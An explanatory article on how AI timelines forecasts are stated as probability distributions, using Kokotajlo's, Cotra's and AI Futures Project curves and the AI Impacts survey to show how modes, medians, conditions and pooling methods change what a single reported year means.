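# Probability distributions and single dates in AI timelines forecasts

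## What a distribution says that a single year does not

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as matching human experts or speeding up economic growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. These forecasts come from individual researchers, small research groups, surveys of the field and forecasting websites. News reports usually reduce them to a single year, but many forecasters publish a probability distribution. They spread 100% of probability over the dates when the milestone might arrive, and some reserve a share for the chance that it never does.

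A forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo shows how much a single year leaves out. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that became widely known for its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In early 2026 his published probability curve covered "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord reports its main figures in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The curve peaked in 2028, the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would exist by then. The chance reached 10% in 2027, 50% in 2030, and 90% only some time after 2050.

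So 2028, 2030 and "some time between next year and the middle of the century" are all fair answers to the question of when Kokotajlo expected TED-AI. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term. Kokotajlo's figures put 28% on the term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next one, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. The most likely single year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the most likely term is the next one, so the "most likely" date depends on the length of the periods being compared.

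Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, brought the group's middle estimates for TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The early-2026 figures are therefore only a worked example and no longer Kokotajlo's view.

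### The parts of a curve

Cumulative probability is the chance that the milestone has arrived by a given date. It never falls as the date moves later, and on Kokotajlo's curve it was 27% for 2028. A percentile is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, so the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving by the 10th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

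The mode is the most likely year, where the curve peaks. The mean is the average of all possible arrival dates, weighted by probability.

AI timelines forecasts are almost never symmetrical, so their mode, median and mean usually differ, and it matters which one is reported. Ord compares three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, of when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were fully remote at the time. All three curves had the same shape, a hump with a long tail to the right, but were stretched by different amounts. Their medians were far apart, though the curves overlapped a good deal.

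A forecast can miss by more years on the late side than on the early side, partly because a milestone that has not arrived yet cannot arrive in the past, but can be delayed by decades if the problem is harder than it looked, money runs out, or a war gets in the way. Uncertainty about speed also has a multiplicative effect on the wait, so misjudging speed by the same factor produces a larger error in years when progress is slower than expected. If a forecaster expects a wait of four years at the present pace, doubling the pace shortens the wait by two years, while halving it adds four.

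### A worked example

The lognormal distribution describes this kind of multiplicative doubt and is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose, for illustration, that the wait for some milestone has a median of 4 years and that the natural logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (sigma) of 1. There are then about two chances in three that the wait falls within a factor of 2.7 of the median, between 1.5 and 10.9 years. The chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/4)), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

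| Statistic | Calculation | Wait | Chance of arrival by then | Wait if there is also a 10% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4e^(−1.28) | 1.1 years | 10% | 1.2 years |
| Mode | 4e^(−1) | 1.5 years | 16% | 1.5 years |
| Median | 4 | 4.0 years | 50% | 4.6 years |
| Mean | 4e^(0.5) | 6.6 years | 69% | not finite |
| 90th percentile | 4e^(1.28) | 14.4 years | 90% | no such date |

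Three people who hold this same curve could report its mode ("a year and a half"), its median ("four years") and its mean ("six or seven years"), and a listener would think they disagreed. A listener could just as easily miss a real disagreement. If one person says "four years" and means the median, and another says "four years" and means the mode, with the same sigma, the second person's median is almost eleven years.

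The distribution's peak, or mode, can be especially misleading. Here, the milestone has only a 16% chance of arriving by then. If the distribution is divided into whole years, the second year is the most likely, with a probability of about one in six, so a forecaster who names that year will probably be wrong.

Even when both sides understand that a date is a median, it doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. If the median stays at four years and sigma falls from 1 to 0.25, the 80% interval narrows from 1.1–14.4 years to 2.9–5.5 years, and the chance of arrival within two years falls from 24% to about 0.3%. Two forecasters with these distributions would both truthfully answer "four years", but only the one with the wider distribution has good reason to prepare for arrival within two years.

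A curve also fixes in advance what its owner should think if nothing happens. Say four years go by and the milestone has not come. Half of the original probability is now gone, and the median of what remains sits at 7.9 years from the start, or 3.9 years further on. The forecast has slid by nearly the whole time elapsed, although the forecaster has learned nothing except that the milestone has not arrived. Somebody who had heard only "four years" would probably see a failed prediction and then a convenient new one. (A forecaster can of course also be wrong and move the date to cover it. With the original curve on record, one can tell the two cases apart.)

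The last column is the chance that the milestone never comes. If that chance is 10%, and the wait otherwise follows the curve above, every cumulative probability falls to nine-tenths of its old value. The median moves only modestly, to 4.6 years, where the old curve reaches 55.6%. The far end changes drastically, because the cumulative probability approaches 90% but never reaches it. The 90th percentile therefore has no date, while the 89th is about 39 years out. The mode stays the same, since scaling the density down does not move its peak.

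The mean is the worst single-number summary of a distribution that gives some probability to AGI never arriving. If that probability is one-tenth, the mean wait is infinite, or undefined if "never" doesn't count as a length of time. Koby Lewis (2026) starts from this puzzle in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* Lewis's first instinct on hearing that someone had a "two-year timeline" was to take the two years as a mean, which is impossible if the person gives any probability to "never". There are ordinary reasons to give it some. Lewis mentions an earlier catastrophe unrelated to AI and an indefinite ban on building AGI.

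One fix is to report the conditional mean, which is the average over only the cases in which the milestone arrives. In the example it remains 6.6 years, but it would also be 6.6 years if the chance of "never" were 60%. This is a serious defect, because a reader could not tell a forecaster who thinks arrival nearly certain from one who thinks it unlikely. The median does depend on the chance of "never", and at 60% it no longer exists, so the forecaster has to say so. Lewis suggests giving any non-negligible chance of "never" alongside the number, which seems right whichever number the forecaster picks.

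### Which number people mean

Lewis guesses that most people who name a timeline mean the median, because forecasting sites and surveys that specify their statistic usually use it. This is a reasonable guess about published figures. There is less evidence about what people mean in conversation and public statements, and some of it suggests they don't always mean the median. One reader replied to Lewis that they usually think in modes, and noted that this makes their timelines look shorter.

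*AI 2027* is the best-known case. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was its authors' modal year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Co-author Eli Lifland still treated the distinction loosely in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He said that the scenario showed what the group thought most likely, and that one could debate "whether that means the median or the mode or whatever". In a right-skewed distribution, the two can be several years apart.

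Forethought quotes two forecasts by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that seem to describe different statistics. In January 2025, he said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely" to come in 2026–2027, which sounds like a mode. A month later, he said it would come "possibly" by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The second forecast is closer to a distribution because it includes a high percentile as well as an early possibility, though a listener still has to guess what probability "almost certainly" stands for.

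Another weakness of the mode is that it can move by a full year when the distribution has barely changed. In the summer of 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project post noted that Kokotajlo's modal year for TED-AI had moved later, from 2027 to 2028, while the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 had fallen only from 25% to 23%. If the reader copied the figures correctly, the forecast had changed little, but anyone who followed only the modal year would have seen a one-year delay. Near a broad peak, neighbouring years have almost equal probability (in the invented example, the second year has 16% and the third 14%), so a tiny adjustment can change which year is the mode.

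Rounding a forecast to the year also adds a small error. AI Futures Project's January 2026 post *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gave Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI as December 2030. Reported as "2030", it sounds most of a year earlier than it is. For older forecasts in the same post that were recorded only as a year, Lifland assumed the middle of that year.

### The milestone and the condition

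Even a complete probability distribution is of little use until the reader knows which milestone it refers to. The common milestones differ more than their names suggest.

TED-AI concerns only cognitive tasks. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, requires that unaided machines do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers, so it also includes physical work and a cost condition. The same surveys ask separately about full automation of labor (FAOL), when all occupations become fully automatable. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its consequences, as AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra defines it by a large jump in economic growth. Ord uses the same name for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were bad.

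Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the least precise of these terms. It means, roughly, human-level ability across most cognitive work, and each author narrows that definition differently. The AI Futures Project uses it in its charts as another name for TED-AI. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI.

Median dates from different forecasters are also hard to compare. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. Kokotajlo's early-2026 median for TED-AI was 2030. Some of the eight-year gap must reflect a real disagreement about the pace of progress, and some must reflect the time it might take for expert-level AI to transform anything. The two medians alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

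Readers of a curve also need to know any condition that the forecaster has attached. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project described its "all-things-considered" forecasts, the final views that its members reach after adjusting their model's output, as forecasts of what will happen in the world. By August the group had found a problem with this description. Its supporting documents implied an allowance for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that the group's members "hadn't thought much about this" and that some of them had assumed the opposite. They decided that their forecasts would from then on be conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

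Making a forecast conditional on nobody slowing AI down is defensible, but it changes what the percentages mean. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by some date if nobody slows AI down, a 30% chance that somebody does, and a 10% chance of arrival by the same date in that case. The overall chance of arrival by that date is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A reader who overlooks the condition would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thinks arrival by that date is more likely than not.

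In the November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause, and its dates assume that this pause does not happen. Some of the difference between the January and November dates may come from the change in the question, so subtracting one from the other is not a reliable way to measure how far the group's views have moved.

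## Distributions built from a model: Cotra's report and the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project produces its probability distributions by running a computer model and then adjusting the output. The best-known precedent is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates when an AI project could afford enough computation to train a transformative model, giving a probability for each year from 2025 to 2100. Cotra asked readers not to share the draft widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as posting only the key graphics on social media.

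### The computation needed

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. The question has several defensible answers, and she kept six and gave each a weight. The weights below are hers, and the middle estimates come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing.

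| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
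| Long horizon | A roughly brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution hypothesis allows | not estimated | 10% |

The "horizon" is roughly how much experience a training run needs before it can tell whether a change to the network helped or hurt. For the network hypotheses, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

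training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the computation per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much data as a person does in one second. *H* is the horizon in subjective seconds, and *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters *P*. Cotra centred *F* on 10^16 and *P* on 3 × 10^14, with α about 0.8. The requirement is proportional to the horizon, so increasing the horizon from one second to one year raises the requirement about thirty-million-fold. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

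Cotra reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so by 2020. She therefore set the probability of requirements below that level to about zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis's distribution, which is one reason she gave that hypothesis a low weight.

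The weights themselves are judgements. David Roodman's April 2020 review, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, directed its main criticism at this "ecumenical" mixing of hypotheses. The mixing seems to have had little effect on the central date, however. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates.

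### From computation to dates

The rest of Cotra's model concerns what developers can afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years or so, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The probability for year *y* is then

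P(*R* / *A*(*y*) ≤ *D*(*y*) × *C*(*y*))

where *R* is the requirement with 2020 algorithms, *A* the improvement in algorithms since then, *D* the dollars available and *C* the FLOP that a dollar buys. Each year the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so more of the distribution over *R* comes within reach.

In Epoch AI's summary, the curve reaches about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its 10th percentile is 2031, its median is 2052, and its 90th percentile is beyond 2100. Cotra stated the median as about 2050, a round number that, as Epoch AI notes, avoids suggesting too much precision. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the 50% point at about 2055 in his plain-language summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*. The five-year difference between Cotra's and Karnofsky's figures is not meaningful.

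The late end of the curve depends heavily on the 10% weight Cotra gave to "none of these". She assumed that in this case TAI would not arrive this century, so her curve could not exceed 90% by 2100. She thought a weight of 25% would also be defensible. Raising only that weight to 25% multiplies every point on the curve by 0.75/0.90, which lowers the chance of TAI by 2050 from 47% to 39% and moves the median well past mid-century.

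A developer who could afford the computation would still need other things to build TAI, including, according to Karnofsky, researchers, experiments, and a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task. On the other hand, someone might find a far cheaper way to build it. Karnofsky says Cotra warns in her report that its probabilities are probably too high for the next few years and too low beyond 50 years.

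Other people's inputs produce quite different curves. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model with some inputs taken from participants in a forecasting tournament. The chance of TAI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20% with the median answers, 32% with the most aggressive and 7% with the most conservative. The forecasters' own timelines were longer still.

Progress from 2020 to 2025 was faster than Cotra had assumed. Astral Codex Ten draws on a review by John Crox, who compared her growth rates, and those of a 2023 successor model by Tom Davidson, with data from those years. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation, but algorithmic efficiency grew by about 200% a year, where they had assumed about 30%. "Effective compute", which combines all these trends, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. If TAI needed a trillion times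 the effective compute of 2020, reaching it would take almost 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She gave *R* a very wide distribution but entered the halving times as single numbers, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that this made the model overconfident. The criticism looks right, because a forecast that puts a wide distribution on one input and fixes the others may still be too narrow, even if the resulting curve looks uncertain enough.

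### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra's own view at the time was close to the model's output, with about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she moved her median to about 2040 and gave probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The odds of TAI by 2036 had roughly tripled, from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65. By her reckoning, what she had seen and thought through since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't.

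Some of the ten-year shift came from a change in the milestone. In 2020, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but by 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten.

Because Cotra published several points on her distribution instead of only the 2040 median, readers could check them against one another. One reader noticed that 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050 imply only a 20% chance of arrival in the 2040s if TAI has not come by 2040, which seemed low. Cotra replied that spending on training could not keep rising so fast for that long, so the yearly chance should fall once the rapid growth ended. Others objected to a remark that put about 10% on arrival by 2026, since that left only 5% for the following four years.

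Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One of its measures, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November, after METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional calculation rather than a new median, and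 she published no curve with it.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model starts from a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group gives each uncertain parameter a distribution, draws a random value from each, simulates the path of progress, and repeats this many times. The arrival dates from these runs form the model's probability distribution.

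The hardest parameter to estimate is how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Until summer 2026 the group set it by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods. One extrapolates AI company revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

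A simplified version of the uplift method uses Kokotajlo's median estimates that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

Each forecaster then weights the three methods, and the model mixes their results into one curve. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, but the same person guessed the parameters for each, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The group acknowledges that it may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views, though its members tried not to look at results while choosing parameters. Lifland saw the simplified model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

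Each forecaster then adjusts the model's curve by hand. Brendan Halstead's model runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems and partly because AI's reliability and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill. This adjustment of about ten percentage points moved the 90th percentile from not long after January 2035 to January 2050.

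| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts used the same model, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Kokotajlo narrowed the curve slightly because the methods agreed, and moved it a month earlier because progress was about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later, citing possible shortages of training data and undiscovered mistakes in the model. All three forecasts assume the fastest technically feasible progress, so regulation doesn't explain any of the late dates.

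### A run with every parameter at its median

Running such a model once with every parameter set to its median gives a single date, but that date may not be the median of all the runs. The two are the same if only one parameter is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction, but they can differ if several are uncertain, depending on how the parameters combine.

Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, and the wait for each follows the lognormal curve from the earlier example, with a median of 4 years and a sigma of 1. A model run with both waits set to their medians gives 4 years. But the chance that both breakthroughs have happened by then is only 25%, and the median wait for both is 6.9 years. If either breakthrough alone were enough, the same run would still give 4 years, but the median wait would be 2.3 years.

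Kokotajlo's figures show a gap of this kind. His median parameters give May 2028 in the simplified calculation, while his final median is November 2027. Part of that six-month difference comes from effects the simplified calculation omits, such as AI research speeding up as AI automates more of it. A simple extrapolation in the November update by Lifland and colleagues is a cleaner example. It gives July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, depending on whether it includes uncertainty about the parameters.

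### The objection of false precision

The inputs to these models are largely guesses, but the results are given as a month or a percentage, on a smooth curve that looks like measured data. Critics have argued that this makes the guesses seem more reliable than they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made a sweeping version of the argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In *Biological Anchors*, a review on Astral Codex Ten that covers the dispute with Cotra, Scott Alexander paraphrases Yudkowsky as saying that people keep attempting such estimates and they never work, and that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another one that shows AGI 30 years away and is exactly as informative as Cotra's. Yudkowsky also declined to give probabilities by year because he worried that the numbers would be worse than the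 intuitions behind them.

Yudkowsky expected AGI well before Cotra's median, either because deep learning would succeed sooner or because researchers would find something better. Alexander, who is also a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks this reasoning has held up. But because Yudkowsky didn't state probabilities, nobody can score how confident he was or find a specific number to correct, as Crox could with Cotra's growth rates.

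Replying to sceptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses they had raised but still finds the method useful for setting rough limits. That is a fair defence of the claim that TAI this century was likely. It is less help for early dates, since Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of TAI arriving as early as many forecasters' current medians.

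The pseudonymous critic titotal made a more technical objection in 2025 to the model behind *AI 2027*. One version of that model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, infinitely many doublings take *T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T* months in total. With a first doubling of four months, the time horizon passes every finite length within 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or at a fraction of a second. The result therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on the data.

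Lifland, who had put the likelihood of faster-than-exponential growth at 45%, replied that a flawed model was still worth publishing because it showed where the dates in *AI 2027* came from and gave other people something to criticise and build on. This is a convincing case for publishing, and titotal's critique is an example of the benefit, but the argument does not show that the dates were reliable. By August 2026 the group was listing disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method, which was one reason it came to prefer coding uplift.

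A model can also end up expressing an opinion its user already held. Kokotajlo has recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, replacing each parameter with the value he thought correct, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. He answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Some people may choose parameters that fit their intuitions and others may revise their intuitions as they work, but the finished distribution doesn't show which happened.

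A distribution built from a model is best read as conditional on the model's structure being right and on the ranges chosen for its inputs. It can show which inputs matter most and how far the forecast dates move when one of them changes. Because the simulation doesn't include the chance that the model's structure is wrong, forecasters adjust for that by hand, and the far percentiles depend more on this adjustment than on the simulation.

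The adjustment can also go in the wrong direction. For *AI 2027*, the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and Lifland moved his own to 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked like the better estimate. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Even Kokotajlo's model-based curve from August, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report below 4%.

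## Distributions pooled from many people: expert surveys and Metaculus

A curve that combines many people's forecasts can be wide because each person is unsure when the milestone will arrive, or because each is fairly sure of a different date. The curve can look the same either way. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, using a panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Across all the questions, individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half of the variation.

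People who have studied the subject for hundreds of hours can still disagree widely. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed the 2023 remote-work forecasts that Ord compares. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach that milestone while companies could still scale up just by buying more of the chips already on the market. Cotra thought it would more likely take until further growth depended on expanding chip production, and this widened her distribution.

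Erdil gave a 50% chance that, in 30 years, a computation-based model would prove to have captured most of what mattered. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra; otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. His curve was therefore already an average of two quite different forecasts.

### Averaging curves and averaging medians

The average of the three medians is 19 years. Averaging the curves instead means averaging the three cumulative probabilities at each date. The comparison below assumes that each forecaster held a lognormal curve with a sigma of 1, as in the earlier worked example. It uses the forecasters' real medians, but the percentages come from these invented curves.

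| Curve | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 4 years | 59% | 95% |
| Cotra's median | 13 years | 17% | 67% |
| Erdil's median | 40 years | 2% | 24% |
| Average of the three curves | 13 years | 26% | 62% |
| One curve at the average median | 19 years | 9% | 52% |

Averaging the medians leaves almost no probability on the early dates that Kokotajlo considered more likely than not, while averaging the curves keeps a third of the probability he gave them. The averaged curve has about the same median as Cotra's, but its 80% interval runs from 2 to 76 years, while hers would run from about 4 to 47.

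The extra width comes from disagreement, and a standard identity measures it:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

On a logarithmic scale, each person's distribution has a variance of 1 and the variance of the means is 0.88, so disagreement accounts for 47% of the total variance. A reader can't work out this share from the averaged curve alone, because three people who agreed with one another but were all very unsure could have produced the same curve.

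### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group, applied this kind of averaging to many more people in October 2023. It invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers took part. The response rate was 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues there that selective participation probably had little effect on the results, but advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

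In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each participant who got a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half got the "fixed-probabilities" wording, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the "fixed-years" wording, which asked for the chance of the milestone arriving within set numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI).

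The two wordings gave inconsistent results, even though both elicit points on the same curve. The 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The raw answers were also inconsistent. The median researcher asked for a date put the 50% point 20 years away, while the median researcher asked for a probability gave only a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Nobody knows which wording gets more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

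They then fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis that AI Impacts published, gives an example of a very poor fit. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most fits were much better, and when Adamczewski used curves that matched every answer exactly, the pooled result hardly changed.

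Finally, Grace and colleagues averaged the individual curves year by year. The pooled curve for HLMI reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The curve for FAOL reached 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

The gap of almost seventy years is hard to justify, because machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and AI Impacts defined both milestones by feasibility rather than adoption. Grace and colleagues suggest that the FAOL question may have made people think of obstacles because it came after questions about particular jobs. They also point out that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, and that some respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and pictured actual adoption.

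That last misreading also appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, which describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The same misreading by respondents might explain their late dates, but AI Impacts asked only about capability.

Quoting "2047" alone therefore omits the 10% chance by 2027 and the 2116 answer to a closely related question. It also makes the forecast sound far more settled than it is, because a change of wording moved the answer from about 2040 to about 2057. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either milestone, six of which gave only the figures for HLMI.

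Respondents may not have realised how far apart they were. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot". But the probabilities respondents gave for HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% at the 15th percentile to 75% at the 85th. The narrow band around the average curve in the published chart shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

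### A second way to pool the same answers

Adamczewski proposed treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and giving them equal weight. He also pooled the respondents' curves by taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
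| Both milestones, median of curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's recalculation puts the middle date for FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The median has the practical advantage of giving the same curve whether one pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. With means, the two methods give very different curves. Some people gave such distant dates for FAOL that the mean answer for its 50% point was about 784,000 years, while the median answer was 70 years.

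The geometric mean of the odds is another popular method. It is more sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.1%, which barely changes an ordinary average. Combining forecasts of 10% and 1% gives about 3.2%, while combining 10% and 0.1% gives 1.0%. Ordinary averages would be 5.5% and 5.05%. But a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% overrides everyone else's, and many respondents gave such answers.

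The median also has a drawback, because it ignores how far the outlying forecasts are from the middle one and so tends to produce a narrower curve. In the three-person example, the median chance of arrival within five years is 17%, while the mean is 26%. The median would still be 17% if Kokotajlo's curve gave 99% instead of 59%. Adamczewski reports "very low" confidence that switching to the median is an improvement.

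He is much more confident about showing the disagreement separately. The middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Showing these ranges reveals much of what the median curve hides.

Adamczewski advises against summarizing the forecasts with the 50% year alone. He would instead say that the surveyed experts think automation of all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. Two dates are better than one because they at least show how wide the distribution is, but they depend on how he pooled the answers. Under the original method, the 20% date for HLMI was 2031, so a reader worried about early arrival would draw quite different conclusions from the two versions.

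### Expected votes reported as probabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute ran into a related problem when it asked its panel about AI progress by 2030. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, reported this as a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

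The share of votes a panellist expects a scenario to receive can differ from the probability they give it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 95% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens. If it doesn't happen, they expect 15% to choose that scenario anyway, because people will judge the same events differently. The expected share is then 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15%, or 23%.

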